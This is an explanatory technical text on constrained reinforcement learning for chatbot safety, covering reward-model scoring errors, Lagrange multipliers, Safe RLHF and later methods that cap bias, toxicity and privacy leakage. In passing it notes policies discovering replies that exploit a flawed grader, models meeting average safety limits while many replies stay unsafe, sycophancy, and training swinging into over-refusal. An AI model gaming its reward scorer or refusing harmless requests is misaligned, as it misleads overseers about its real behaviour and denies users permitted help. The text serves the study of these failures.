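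### Flaws in the scorers themselves

How a policy exploits a reward depends partly on which outputs its scorers score too highly. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, including the top-ranked model on the RewardBench 2 benchmark. "Bias" in this paper means a systematic scoring error, not prejudice against a group.

For school mathematics problems, the researchers compared each wrong answer with a concise correct one of about 170 words and a wordy correct one of about 480. An older reward model gave wordy answers higher scores. Several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove that tendency, sometimes ranked a concise wrong answer above a wordy correct one. All five models also gave lower scores to answers that expressed doubt. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the correct answer made the models 22.6% less accurate,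 on average, at picking it, and they scored confident wrong answers above doubtful ones.

A reward model that favours confidence can work against ethical penalties, because careful replies are often hedged. A reply that declines to guess somebody's medical condition, or says that the evidence about a group is uncertain, may lose helpfulness points for its tone. The privacy or bias penalty has to outweigh that loss before it has any effect. Lamparth and colleagues used the benchmark's top-ranked reward model in their length experiment, so the policy that became overconfident was trained with a reward model that favours confidence.

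Fein and colleagues corrected some of these errors without retraining. They averaged a reward model's internal activations for hedged answers, subtracted the average for direct answers, and removed the resulting direction from the activations before the model computed its score. This reduced the errors related to length, doubt and the order of answers, with no significant loss of accuracy on RewardBench 2. It did not work well for sycophancy or for a preference for particular models' writing styles, which seem to be harder to separate from the rest of what the reward model has learned. The remaining sycophancy is a concern because a user may ask the language model to agree with a stereotype.

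Another approach restricts what the reward model can learn. *From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) turns the published constitution of Anthropic's Claude models into a rubric of 329 separately scored behaviours and uses 89 of them. The reward is a weighted sum of their scores. A language model ranked sample replies using the constitution as its guide, and the researchers fitted the weights to those rankings.

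Because the weights were visible, the researchers could see that the fitted reward for Gemma 3 12B, one of the three models tested, mistakenly gave sycophancy a positive weight, although the constitution discourages it. They replaced this with a penalty, then had the trained models rate the same text after the user had claimed to like or dislike it. The gap between the two ratings shrank substantially in all three models but didn't vanish. Part of the remaining gap comes from scoring errors. If the grader mistakenly gives the more sycophantic of two replies the lower sycophancy score, even a very large penalty favours that reply.

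Gaebler and colleagues tested for prejudice with a task in which a model recommends one of two jobs, one held mostly by women and the other mostly by men. They deliberately corrupted the training labels by switching a growing share of the preferences towards the stereotyped choice. Ordinary reward models learned the bias and passed it on to the policies, which also became more stereotyped when recommending films. With the rubric, the share of stereotyped recommendations hardly changed.

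The rubric's protection comes from how it defines discrimination. The grader compares a reply with fresh replies to the same prompt with the demographic details removed, and scores whether the treatment differs. The score doesn't record which group benefits, so no weight on it can specifically reward recommending nursing to women. Bias could still enter through another item that happens to correlate with stereotyped choices, but little did in this experiment.

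The optimisation in these tests was mild. For each prompt, the researchers picked the best reply from a fixed set of candidates and trained the policy to imitate it. In reinforcement learning, a policy keeps writing new replies and can discover ones that exploit the grader. Gaebler and colleagues leave open whether the rubric would still work under those conditions. They also found that raising the weight on fulfilling requests made all three models both more helpful and more harmful, so separate weights don't remove a real conflict between goals.

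## How does constrained policy optimisation replace fixed weights?

In constrained policy optimisation, the designer sets a limit on each harm and the training software finds the weights. For bias, toxicity and leakage, the problem is to maximise average helpfulness while keeping

- average bias ≤ d_b
- average toxicity ≤ d_t
- average leakage ≤ d_p

Each harm now has its own constraint, with a limit d set to the highest average level of that harm the designer will accept. The limits apply separately, so reducing toxicity below its limit does not allow the policy to leak more private data. But because each limit applies to an average across prompts, the policy can still leak private data on one prompt if it leaks little enough on others.

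### Adding limits to a decision process

Researchers usually describe a reinforcement learning task as a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, the actions available in them, the probability that each action leads to each next state, a reward for each step and a rule for where the process starts. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action. A constrained Markov decision process adds one or more cost functions, each with a limit. If J_k(π) is the total of cost k that a policy π can expect to run up, the policy is feasible when

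J_k(π) ≤ d_k for every cost k

and the task is to find the feasible policy with the highest expected reward.

*Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (Chen, As and Krause, 2025) applies this definition to text. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the next state is the text with that token added, until the model ends its reply. When a scorer judges only the finished reply, the earlier tokens score zero and the last token gets the whole score. J_k is then the average score over prompts and replies.

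### From limits to multipliers

Training algorithms such as PPO maximise one number and have no place to enter a limit. The standard way round this is to build the limits into a new objective, the Lagrangian:

L = H − λ_b (B − d_b) − λ_t (T − d_t) − λ_p (P − d_p)

H, B, T and P are the policy's average helpfulness, bias, toxicity and leakage. Each λ is a Lagrange multiplier, a non-negative weight that changes during training.

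We can see why this works by imagining an opponent who sees the policy and then picks the multipliers that minimise L. If the policy leaks more than the limit allows, P − d_p is positive, and the opponent can lower L without bound by raising λ_p. If the policy stays within every limit, no bracket is positive, so the opponent can do no better than set all the multipliers to zero, which leaves L equal to H. The policy that does best against this opponent is therefore the most helpful one within the limits. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes constrained training as preparing for the worst case in a set of possible objectives.

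An infinite penalty can't be used for training, so practical methods reverse the order, choosing the multipliers first and then optimising the policy for them. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) gives the usual conditions under which this reversal makes no difference. The policy must be free to assign any probabilities to any replies, and at least one policy must stay strictly below every limit (Slater's condition). A real network can't produce every set of probabilities, so for a chatbot the equivalence is only approximate.

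The reversed problem splits into two steps that the software can alternate. While the multipliers stay fixed, the terms with d are constants, and the policy only has to maximise a familiar reward:

help − λ_b · bias − λ_t · toxicity − λ_p · leak

While the policy stays fixed, the slope of L with respect to λ_p is −(P − d_p). Moving downhill therefore means raising λ_p if leakage exceeds its limit and lowering it otherwise, but never below zero. In pseudocode, with α as the step size for the multipliers:

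```
choose starting values of at least 0 for λ_bias, λ_toxicity, λ_leak
repeat until training ends:
    take a batch of prompts and write replies with the current policy
    score every reply for help, bias, toxicity and leak
    for each reply:
        reward = help − λ_bias · bias
                      − λ_toxicity · toxicity
                      − λ_leak · leak
    update the policy on these rewards (PPO or GRPO, with a KL penalty)
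    for each harm k in (bias, toxicity, leak):
        excess = batch average of k − limit for k
        λ_k = max(0, λ_k + α · excess)
```

Suppose the limits are 0.05 for bias, 0.02 for toxicity and 0.01 for leakage, every multiplier is 1, and α is 5. A batch of replies averages 0.04 for bias, 0.05 for toxicity and 0.03 for leakage. The bias multiplier falls to 0.95, the toxicity multiplier rises to 1.15 and the leakage multiplier rises to 1.10. These new multipliers weight the penalties in the reward for the next batch.

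If a harm ends up below its limit, its multiplier should end at zero, a property called complementary slackness. Training then stops pushing the policy to reduce that harm further, which removes one of the pressures towards refusing harmless requests. A positive multiplier at the solution measures how much helpfulness would rise per unit if the limit were relaxed slightly. If λ_p settles at 1.5, relaxing the leakage limit by 0.01 would raise the best achievable helpfulness by about 0.015.

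Methods differ in how much they train the policy between changes to the multipliers. Li, Ju and Shroff distinguish those that take a few policy steps between changes, those that train the policy almost to completion before each change, and those that find the multipliers before training any policy. The last kind is possible because, with a KL penalty, the exp(reward / β) rule gives the best policy for any multipliers, so the software can search for the right ones using only the starting model. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model's parameters unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost during generation.

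In GRPO, raising the toxicity multiplier also changes the effective weights of helpfulness and privacy, so the policy may leak more private information even though the privacy multiplier is unchanged. In Constrained GRPO, Girgis and colleagues avoid this by normalising each score separately before applying the multipliers. They also make the multipliers and the weight on helpfulness add up to 1, so a badly exceeded limit can dominate the update without making it larger. They acknowledge that the resulting method no longer optimises exactly the original Lagrangian. They tested it on simulated driving, mathematics, and a grid game with 1% limits on stepping into lava and on running low on battery, but not on harmful text. *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026) applied the method to language-model agents in a clinical setting, with one multiplier for safety and another for the cost of diagnosis.

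### The parcel example with a limit

In the parcel example, no fixed weight made an even mix of the full disclosure (A) and the refusal (C) score higher than every other mix of the two. Suppose the designer instead limits average leakage to 0.5. The most helpful policy within this limit gives A and C half the time each, for an average helpfulness of 0.5. Always giving the partial disclosure (B) also meets the limit, but its helpfulness is 0.4.

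The multiplier finds this solution. For each value of λ, the table gives the highest L that any policy can reach.

| Multiplier λ | Best reply | Highest L |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | A | 0.55 |
| 1 | A and C tie | 0.50 |
| 1.1 | C | 0.55 |

The lowest of these values is at λ = 1, and it equals the helpfulness of the best feasible policy, as the theory predicts. All mixtures of A and C still earn the same reward there, but the multiplier step pushes the policy towards one of them. If the policy gives A more than half the time, leakage exceeds 0.5 and λ rises, which favours C. If it gives A less than half the time, λ falls, which favours A. The two steps balance only at an even split, although the policy can oscillate around it if it changes too much in response to λ.

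A KL penalty makes the solution unique. If the starting model writes the three replies equally often and β is 0.1, the multiplier again settles at 1. The rewards are then 0 for A, −0.1 for B and 0 for C, and the best policy writes A 42% of the time, B 16% and C 42%. Average leakage is exactly 0.5, and average helpfulness is 0.48.

Changing the limit shows how hard it would be to choose the weight by hand. With a limit of 0.1 and the same KL penalty, the multiplier settles at about 1.27, and the shares become 6%, 8% and 86%. Raising the weight by about a quarter has cut leakage by four-fifths. Without a KL penalty, the correct multiplier would be 1 for any limit between 0 and 1, so the designer could infer almost nothing from the weight alone about how much the model would leak.

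However, a limit on average leakage does not make the policy choose B. A designer who thinks one full disclosure is much worse than two partial ones has to limit a different quantity, such as the squared leak. If the average squared leak is limited to 0.25 and there is no KL penalty, the best policy always gives B. B meets this limit exactly, while a mixture of A and C could give A only a quarter of the time and would have an average helpfulness of 0.25.

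### Constrained Policy Optimization

"Constrained policy optimisation" is also the name of a particular algorithm, CPO, which Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, developed for robots. Learned multipliers promise a feasible policy only at the end of training. While they are still adjusting, the policy can exceed its limits, which may be unacceptable if a robot arm is learning in a factory with people nearby. CPO tries to keep every intermediate policy within the limits. At each update it solves a small problem of its own:

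maximise the estimated gain in reward, subject to

- current cost + estimated change in cost ≤ limit, for every cost
- average KL divergence from the current policy ≤ δ

The second condition defines a trust region, the set of policies close enough to the current one that its data still gives reliable estimates for them. The usual KL penalty in chatbot training instead measures distance from the model that training began with. CPO calculates new multipliers at every update rather than adjusting the old ones. It then checks the proposed step against the collected data and shortens it if the estimated cost is above the limit. When no policy in the trust region seems to meet the limit, CPO leaves the reward out of that update and only reduces the cost.

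Achiam and colleagues prove a bound on how far an update can overshoot:

cost of new policy ≤ limit + √(2δ) · γ · ε / (1 − γ)²

γ is a discount factor that makes later costs count for less, and ε is the most that the new policy's choice of action would change the expected cost in any state. The bound can be very loose. With γ at 0.99, δ at 0.01 and ε at 0.1, it allows an overshoot of 140, although the total discounted cost can't exceed 100 if each step costs at most 1. A chatbot designer could treat the whole reply as one action, which makes γ zero and removes the overshoot term, but errors from estimating costs on a limited sample of replies would remain.

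The experiments are more persuasive than the bound. In one task, simulated robots earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower zone. CPO brought the cost almost directly to its limit, while learned multipliers often corrected too much or too little. The researchers also tried fixed penalties on a four-legged robot. With a penalty of 1, its costs were very high, and with a penalty of 5, it never learned to earn any reward. They tested only one other value, 50, so a penalty between 1 and 5 might have worked, but a designer would have had to search for it.

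In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Ray, Achiam and Amodei compared CPO with learned multipliers on a new set of simulated robot tasks and were surprised to find that CPO now did worse. Achiam had also led the work on CPO, so bias against it is an unlikely explanation. *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2020) notes that approximation errors make CPO violate its constraints, and that the extra steps it takes to recover don't always work. CPO also has to estimate how the KL divergence curves around the current policy. Its inventors did this for networks with two hidden layers of 64 and 32 units, far smaller than a language model.

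### Safe RLHF

The simpler alternative, PPO with learned multipliers, is called PPO-Lagrangian. *Safe RLHF*, from a team at Peking University, applied it to language models. The team describes the work as the first to combine constrained reinforcement learning with RLHF.

The Peking team first collected separate judgments of helpfulness and safety, following a scheme from *BeaverTails* (2023). Annotators labelled each reply safe or unsafe, then ranked the replies once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. They agreed with one another 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference.

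The team trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harmlessness data, which included rankings and safe or unsafe labels. The labels were necessary because rankings determine only the differences between scores, while a cost limit must be measured from a fixed zero. Training treats each label as a comparison with an imaginary reply on the border between safe and unsafe, whose cost is 0, so harmful replies should score above 0 and harmless ones below 0.

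The original aim was for every reply to have a cost of at most 0. Reinforcement learning could not easily guarantee that, so the team limited the average cost instead. After each batch, the software updates the policy on

(helpfulness − λ · cost) / (1 + λ)

and adjusts λ according to a running average of the cost. The division keeps the updates from growing as λ rises. At λ = 1, helpfulness and cost each have a weight of 0.5, and at λ = 4 they have weights of 0.2 and 0.8. The software changes the logarithm of λ, not λ itself, so the multiplier can shrink towards zero but can't become negative.

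The team put Alpaca-7B, a small open chatbot, through three rounds of this training. Each round used new replies, new labels and newly trained reward and cost models. From the second round on, researchers also attacked the model with prompts designed to draw out harmful answers and added the prompts that worked to the training set. The limit on average cost was 0 in the first round and −3 in the other two. On the team's test prompts, the share of replies that annotators judged harmful fell from 53.1% to 2.5%. Human judges rated the final model 364 Elo points above Alpaca for helpfulness and 238 points above it for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, this means they would prefer its replies about 89% of the time for helpfulness and 80% for harmlessness.

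These results show that the whole procedure worked, but three rounds of fresh data and attacks could also have improved a model trained with fixed weights. In a more direct test of the multiplier, the team trained models on helpfulness minus a fixed weight times the cost, using weights of 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100, and had GPT-4 compare their replies with Alpaca's. The lowest two weights favoured helpfulness at the expense of safety, while the highest three favoured safety at the expense of helpfulness. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance but still improved the model less than Safe RLHF did.

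In theory, some fixed weight should match Safe RLHF, because the best policy under a limit also maximises a weighted sum with the final multiplier as its weight. Safe RLHF may therefore have done better because the seven trials missed a good fixed weight, or because λ changed during training. A changing weight can help even if its final value has no particular advantage, because it can be high while the model is still unsafe and fall before the model becomes evasive. The experiment supports learned multipliers as a training method, but it doesn't show that they reach trade-offs no fixed weight could.

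Safe RLHF uses only one cost and one multiplier, but the team lists more categories of preference as future work. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the method to models that also read images.

### Minimum levels for several rewards

*L3Ms* (Dhillon, Shi and colleagues, 2024) limits several scores at once by setting minimum levels of desirable properties. A minimum of 0.95 for "free of toxicity" is the same as a maximum of 0.05 for toxicity. A larger change is combining the constrained stage with supervised fine-tuning, so the model learns to imitate good replies while the limits apply to the replies it writes itself. This removes the need for a KL penalty and a frozen copy of the starting model in memory.

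Dhillon and colleagues also replace the learned multipliers with a logarithmic barrier, a penalty that grows steeply as a score approaches its minimum. The barrier has the same effect on the update as a multiplier of

λ = μ / (k · max(margin, μ²))

where k is the number of limits, the margin is how far the average score is above its minimum, and μ is a setting that the software gradually reduces. With two limits and μ at 0.01, a score that clears its minimum by 0.5 has a multiplier of 0.01, and one that misses its minimum has a multiplier of 50. The multiplier therefore follows directly from the current margin. The researchers chose this design because, in their experience, learned multipliers are extremely sensitive to the step size.

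One test kept the average length of replies within a set range, which fixed weights can't do. Suppose a designer wants replies to average 75 to 87.5 tokens. If the reward includes both a bonus and a penalty for length, their weighted sum always favours longer replies, shorter replies or neither, so it never peaks inside the range. With limits at both ends of the range, the model's replies averaged 82.9 tokens, compared with 121.6 after ordinary fine-tuning. With limits of 100 and 112.5, they averaged 104.8. The models predicted the reference replies almost as well as before.

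In a second experiment, the researchers set minimum scores for helpfulness and harmlessness, using two reward models whose scores tend to move in opposite directions. The barrier method met all seven pairs of minimums they tried. They also trained models with learned multipliers on three of the pairs. These models met the minimums too, but overshot them and did slightly worse at the imitation task. On that task, where lower scores are better, the barrier models scored between 0.814 and 0.820 and the multiplier models between 0.822 and 0.825, a small difference compared with the standard deviation of about 0.3 across individual test examples. The researchers had also adapted the multiplier method to their own set-up, without its usual KL penalty, so the result is weak evidence against methods like Safe RLHF.

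### Choosing the limits

Ray and colleagues object to fixed penalties partly because a designer can't calculate from a safety requirement which weight will satisfy it, and finds out only by training the model. With a constraint, the designer can set the requirement itself as the limit. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a paper on training characters for video games, has designers state how often certain events should happen. It found that adjusting reward weights by hand became much harder as the desired behaviour grew more complex.

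A limit is easiest to understand when the cost is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, as in Constrained GRPO, because the average cost is then the share of replies that break the rule. Managers, customers and regulators can discuss a limit such as "at most 1% of replies disclose a private detail", and an auditor can test it without knowing how the model was trained. If 1% of replies disclosed a private detail, a random sample of 300 would contain no disclosures only about 5% of the time, so finding none in a sample of that size is fairly good evidence that the rate is below 1%.

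The limit of −3 in Safe RLHF is much harder to interpret because it is on a learned scale and has no obvious meaning outside the training program. By the usual conversion, the cost model gives a reply with a cost of −3 a 95% chance of being safe. But a policy could also average −3 if 90% of its replies had a cost of −4 and the other 10%, almost certainly harmful, had a cost of +6.

Critics say that constrained training only moves the design problem from the reward to the cost function, since a designer can get either one wrong. Ray and colleagues reply that engineers can learn costs from human judgements, just as they learn rewards. They also expect costs to carry over between tasks better than rewards do. A rule against hitting people applies to a robot whatever it is assembling, whereas a reward for assembling one product is of little use for the next. This is plausible for penalties on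 insults, which are rarely welcome in any chatbot, but less so for privacy penalties, because what counts as a leak depends on the context. If the scorer misses some leaks, the real leak rate can also exceed the limit even when the measured rate is well below it.

The designer also has to choose the limits. A limit of zero for a serious harm such as leakage fails Slater's condition, because leakage can't go below zero and so no policy can meet the limit with room to spare. In the parcel example with a KL penalty, the policy always gives replies A and B some small probability, so average leakage never reaches zero and the multiplier keeps rising. The designer could filter out those replies or accept a small positive limit.

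Several limits may also be impossible to meet together, even if each is achievable alone. In *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026), a sufficient condition for the theory to work with several limits is that a single policy satisfies all of them with room to spare. Limits on bias, toxicity and leakage alone usually meet this condition, because a policy that refuses every request does almost none of the three harms. The conflict appears when the designer also requires a minimum helpfulness or a maximum refusal rate to rule out such a policy.

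In the parcel example, average helpfulness can never exceed average leakage, so no mixture of the three replies can achieve helpfulness of at least 0.5 and leakage of at most 0.3. If a designer set both requirements, each with its own multiplier, both multipliers would keep rising, one favouring more disclosure and the other less. Steadily growing multipliers are therefore a useful warning during training, though they don't show which requirement is unreasonable. The designer might relax one of the requirements or look for a better reply. Both requirements might be easy to meet if the chatbot could tell the customer that the parcel is with a neighbour and offer to arrange its return, without giving any of the neighbour's details.

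## Do constrained methods keep harms within their limits?

Constrained training often brings the average harm close to its limit, at least on the training prompts and as measured by the scorer used in training. Many replies can still be harmful. For example, a chatbot can meet an average limit on privacy harm and still disclose someone's address. The usual guarantees also don't cover the model from the end of training, which is the one a company releases.

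### Safe replies that offset harmful ones

A limit on average cost lets very safe replies offset harmful ones. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this safety compensation. In their example, a model's replies to two prompts have costs of −10 and 5. Safe RLHF counts a reply as safe if its cost is at most 0, so the average of −2.5 meets the limit even though the second reply is unsafe.

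The learned cost scale makes this worse. Under the usual conversion from cost to probability, a reply with a cost of 5 has a 0.7% chance of being safe, a reply at −5 has a 99.3% chance, and a reply at −15 is almost certainly safe. Moving a reply from −5 to −15 therefore barely changes its chance of being safe, yet it lowers the average cost as much as turning a harmful reply at 5 into a safe one at −5.

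Peng and colleagues found in experiments that a model can meet its cost limit on average while many of its replies are unsafe. When they trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model with Safe RLHF, its average cost fell from 7.51 to −6.92, far below the limit of 0, but the cost model still classified 23% of its replies as unsafe. In another trial, they started with a model that already met the limit on average, although nearly half its replies were unsafe. Training with the ordinary constraint did not make it safer.

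Their own method, RePO, counts only the harmful part of each reply's cost:

reward = help − λ · max(cost, 0)

An average of non-negative numbers is 0 only if all of them are 0, so the constraint now requires every reply to be safe. In each batch, the software trains on the safe replies for helpfulness alone and on the unsafe ones for both helpfulness and cost. Like a leakage limit of zero, this constraint fails Slater's condition, so λ is not a true Lagrange multiplier. λ never falls, and it stops rising only when it reaches a ceiling the designer sets or when no reply is unsafe.

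| Model and method | Average cost | Safe according to the cost model | Safe according to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B, RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama 3.2, Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama 3.2, RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

RePO was safer by both measures and slightly raised the average helpfulness score, while Safe RLHF lowered it. The Llama rows are the better comparison because Peng and colleagues trained both of those models, but took the Alpaca version of Safe RLHF from its developers. The last two columns don't measure quite the same thing, since GPT-4 mostly judged replies to different prompts. GPT-4 still considered more than a quarter of RePO's replies unsafe.

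Scores that can't go below 0 are less prone to this problem. Suppose a designer limits average leakage to 0.01, where leakage is the share of somebody's private details that a reply discloses. A clean reply scores 0, not a negative number that could offset a bad reply's score, so at most 2% of replies can disclose half the details or more. But those leaks could still all affect the same people. If 5% of prompts ask about private individuals, the policy could disclose everything in a fifth of its replies to those prompts, disclose nothing in any other reply, and still meet the limit. The designer would need a separate limit for that kind of prompt.

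### Limiting the whole distribution of costs

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, compare the trained policy's costs with the starting model's at every level of severity. We can picture this as sorting a thousand replies from each model by cost and pairing them by rank. If the trained policy's reply never has a higher cost than the starting model's reply at the same rank, the trained policy's costs are stochastically smaller. This means the trained policy is no more likely than the starting model to write a reply whose cost exceeds any given threshold.

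Two models often can't be compared this way, because one is better at some ranks and worse at others. The researchers' method, RAD, therefore averages the improvements over all ranks, counting any deterioration as 0, and requires the average to reach a set minimum (they used 10).

A policy can meet this requirement even if its worst reply becomes much worse. Suppose that four replies from the starting model have costs of −2, 0, 2 and 4, and four from the trained policy have costs of −30, −20, 2 and 10. The increase from 4 to 10 counts as zero improvement, so the average improvement is (28 + 20 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 12, which passes. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't by itself establish that the new costs are lower throughout. They report that deterioration typically shrinks towards zero by the end of training, but the constraint doesn't require this.

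Weighting the ranks helps. If all the weight goes to the worst quarter of replies, the policy in the example scores 0 and fails. The designer of a medical chatbot might choose this weighting, while a designer who cares only about the average could weight all ranks equally.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on the BeaverTails data with seven RAD weightings, three runs each, and gave Safe RLHF a comparable limit of −10. On average, the cost model rated 93% of Safe RLHF's replies safe. The share was 97% with weight only on the most harmful replies, 96% with three weightings that rise smoothly towards the harmful end, 94% with a simple linear rise, 92% with equal weights, and 88% with a weighting concentrated on a single percentile. The paper describes the RAD models as consistently safer than Safe RLHF, but the equal and single-percentile weightings had lower averages than Safe RLHF and varied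 most between runs.

The version with weight only on the worst replies had a higher average cost than Safe RLHF, but the cost of its worst replies was much lower. It was also less helpful according to the reward model. A designer who fears a few severe leaks more than many trivial ones might want this trade, which a limit on the average cost can't specify. The gain was small on HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training. GPT-4o-mini judged this version less harmful than Safe RLHF in 28.6% of comparisons and more harmful in 24.9%, with the rest tied.

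RAD also sets its limit relative to the starting model. If that model leaks in 20% of its replies, improving on it at every rank doesn't guarantee a leak rate below 1%, so a company couldn't present the constraint to a regulator as a cap on leaks.

### Limits estimated from a sample

The true average harm over all possible replies is unknown, so the software estimates it from a batch. During training it tries thousands of slightly different policies, and some will look safe only because their batches happened to contain few bad replies. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, address this by testing the finished model on prompts not used in training.

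Their method, HC-RLHF, first trains the policy under a deliberately pessimistic constraint, which adds a multiple of the standard deviation to the average cost. It then scores the model's replies to m held-out prompts and calculates an upper bound on the true average:

upper bound = sample average + t · (standard deviation / √m)

The factor t comes from Student's t-distribution and depends on δ, the chance of error that the designer accepts. If the bound is within the limit, the method returns the model. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the designer can go back to an earlier model or collect more data.

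Suppose the limit is 0, δ is 10%, and the replies have an average cost of −0.5 with a standard deviation of 8. With 400 held-out replies, the upper bound is about 0.01, so the model fails even though its measured average is below the limit. With 1,000 replies, the bound is −0.18 and the model passes.

The whole procedure is guaranteed to return a model with a true average cost above the limit at most 10% of the time. A model that passes could still have less than a 90% chance of being safe. For example, if training produced only unsafe models, up to a tenth of them could pass, and every model returned would be unsafe.

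The proof assumes that the held-out samples are independent and come from the same distribution, that their average is normally distributed, and that users' prompts resemble the test prompts. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues note that the last assumption can fail when people rephrase harmful requests to avoid detection.

The normal distribution is usually a good approximation for large samples, but it can be inaccurate for rare harms. Suppose a model leaks in 1% of its replies, the limit is 0.5%, and the test uses 200 replies. The chance that none of them contains a leak is 0.99²⁰⁰, or 13%. The sample average and standard deviation are then both 0, so the upper bound is 0 and the model passes. The test therefore wrongly passes this model 13% of the time, although the designer chose an error rate of 10%. An exact calculation for yes-or-no outcomes avoids this problem but requires more data.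 To establish a rate below 0.5% with 90% confidence, the test would need about 460 replies with no leaks.

In 30 trials with Qwen2-1.5B and δ at 10%, HC-RLHF never returned an unsafe model. If the true error rate were 10%, the chance of seeing no unsafe models in 30 independent trials would be only 4%. However, every model passed the final test, so these trials are mostly evidence for the pessimistic training and little evidence of whether the test can catch a bad model. The researchers also trained a Llama model under five limits, from 0 down to −12. Safe RLHF missed the two strictest limits and HC-RLHF met all five, with a single run for each.

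A designer with limits on bias, toxicity and leakage could run the test once for each limit. The chances of error can add up, so each test would need a δ of about 3.3% to keep the total below 10%.

### Why training can swing between leaking and refusing

A Lagrange multiplier responds to what the policy has already done. It rises after every batch while leakage is above its limit, so it peaks just as leakage comes down to the limit. Leaks then still carry a heavy penalty, so the policy keeps moving towards refusal. The multiplier now falls, but by the time it is low enough to stop this movement, the policy may be refusing far too often, and it then moves back towards leaking.

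Li, Ju and Shroff illustrate the problem with a simple game. One player picks x to make the product xy large, and the other picks y to make it small. The solution is x = y = 0. If both players take small steps of size α in the direction that helps them, then

new x² + new y² = (1 + α²) · (x² + y²)

With α at 0.1, the players are 64% further from the solution after 100 steps than at the start. They circle the solution, so their average position can be close to it even when their latest position isn't.

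This is why classical guarantees cover an average of policies. In the parcel example, a run that spent half its time always disclosing the neighbour's details and half always refusing would average exactly 0.5 leakage, as required, but the final policy would be a bad product either way. A company could store every version of the model and pick one at random for each conversation, but this would be expensive, and some customers would still get the version that leaks. Averaging the networks' parameters doesn't average their behaviour. A KL penalty dampens the swings, but Li, Ju and Shroff point out that it doesn't ensure they die out.

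Their remedy is to adjust the multiplier using a forecast of how far the next batch will be over the limit. Ordinary training changes the multiplier in proportion to the latest batch's excess over the limit. The optimistic version uses 2 × (latest excess) − (previous excess) instead. Suppose leakage was 0.04 above its limit in the previous batch and is 0.01 above it now. Ordinary training raises the multiplier again because leakage is still over the limit. The optimistic version gives 0.02 − 0.04 = −0.02 and lowers the multiplier, because leakage is on course to fall below the limit.

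The researchers prove that a fuller version, which also makes a forecast for the policy, brings the final policy and multipliers steadily closer to the solution. The proof assumes that

- some policy meets every limit with room to spare
- all the scores are bounded
- the starting model gives every reply at least some minimum probability
- the policy can assign any probabilities to replies, and the software computes averages exactly.

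A real network meets neither part of the last assumption. For networks, the researchers prove only that the final policy gets within some distance of the solution, and this proof requires further assumptions about how smoothly the policy changes with its parameters and how large the errors in each update can be. The distance depends on those errors and on the minimum probability. A particular reply of several hundred tokens can have an extremely small probability, so the result may guarantee little about a real chatbot.

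The experiments show that the forecast can help, but not how often it is needed. In a toy problem with two replies, the policy could give the more rewarding one at most 30% of the time. With step sizes of 0.6, ordinary training swung more and more widely, while the optimistic version settled. Near the solution, if the policy and multiplier update together, each ordinary step of size α multiplies the square of the swing by roughly 1 − 0.05α + 0.21α². This factor is 1.05 for a step of 0.6 but below 1 for any step smaller than about 0.24, so smaller steps would also have stabilised training in this example. In a test on Alpaca-7B with Safe RLHF's reward and cost models, the researchers again chose large steps, deliberately destabilising ordinary training. The optimistic version met the safety limit and scored better on both helpfulness and safety. Their theory covers any number of limits, but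 this experiment used one.

### A fixed penalty above the limit

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, remove the moving multiplier altogether. Their method, CS-RLHF, maximises

average help − λ · max(average cost − limit, 0)

with λ fixed. Below the limit the penalty disappears, and above it the penalty grows with the excess.

This method also uses a fixed weight, but the parcel example shows how its effect differs from that of an ordinary weighted penalty. With an ordinary penalty, no weight made the even mix of full disclosure and refusal the only best policy. Now suppose the penalty applies only to average leakage above 0.5. At any weight greater than 1, disclosing more than half the time loses more through the penalty than it gains in helpfulness, and disclosing less than half the time reduces helpfulness when the penalty is already zero. The even mix is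 therefore the single best policy whether the weight is 2, 20 or 200, so the designer only needs to set the weight high enough.

Pandit and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If helpfulness can't exceed R and λ is at least R/ε, the best policy under their formula exceeds the limit by at most ε and is at least as helpful as the best policy that obeys the limit. This is because the penalty for exceeding the limit by more than ε would be larger than any possible gain in helpfulness. The proof assumes helpfulness is never negative. If it can fall as low as −R, λ must be at least 2R/ε.

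In practice the weight still needs tuning, although choosing it is a milder problem than before. If helpfulness runs from 0 to 1 and the designer will accept leakage up to 0.001 above the limit, the theorem requires a weight of 1,000. A policy close to the limit would then get no push against leaking after one batch and an enormous one after the next. Pandit and colleagues tried several values and used a moderate weight, and they say the right choice depends on the task. With λ at 30, every reply in their test was safe, including replies to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training), but many replies became much less helpful. In theory a high weight shouldn't reduce helpfulness, because the penalty stops at the limit, so the loss probably comes from updates that overshoot the limit.

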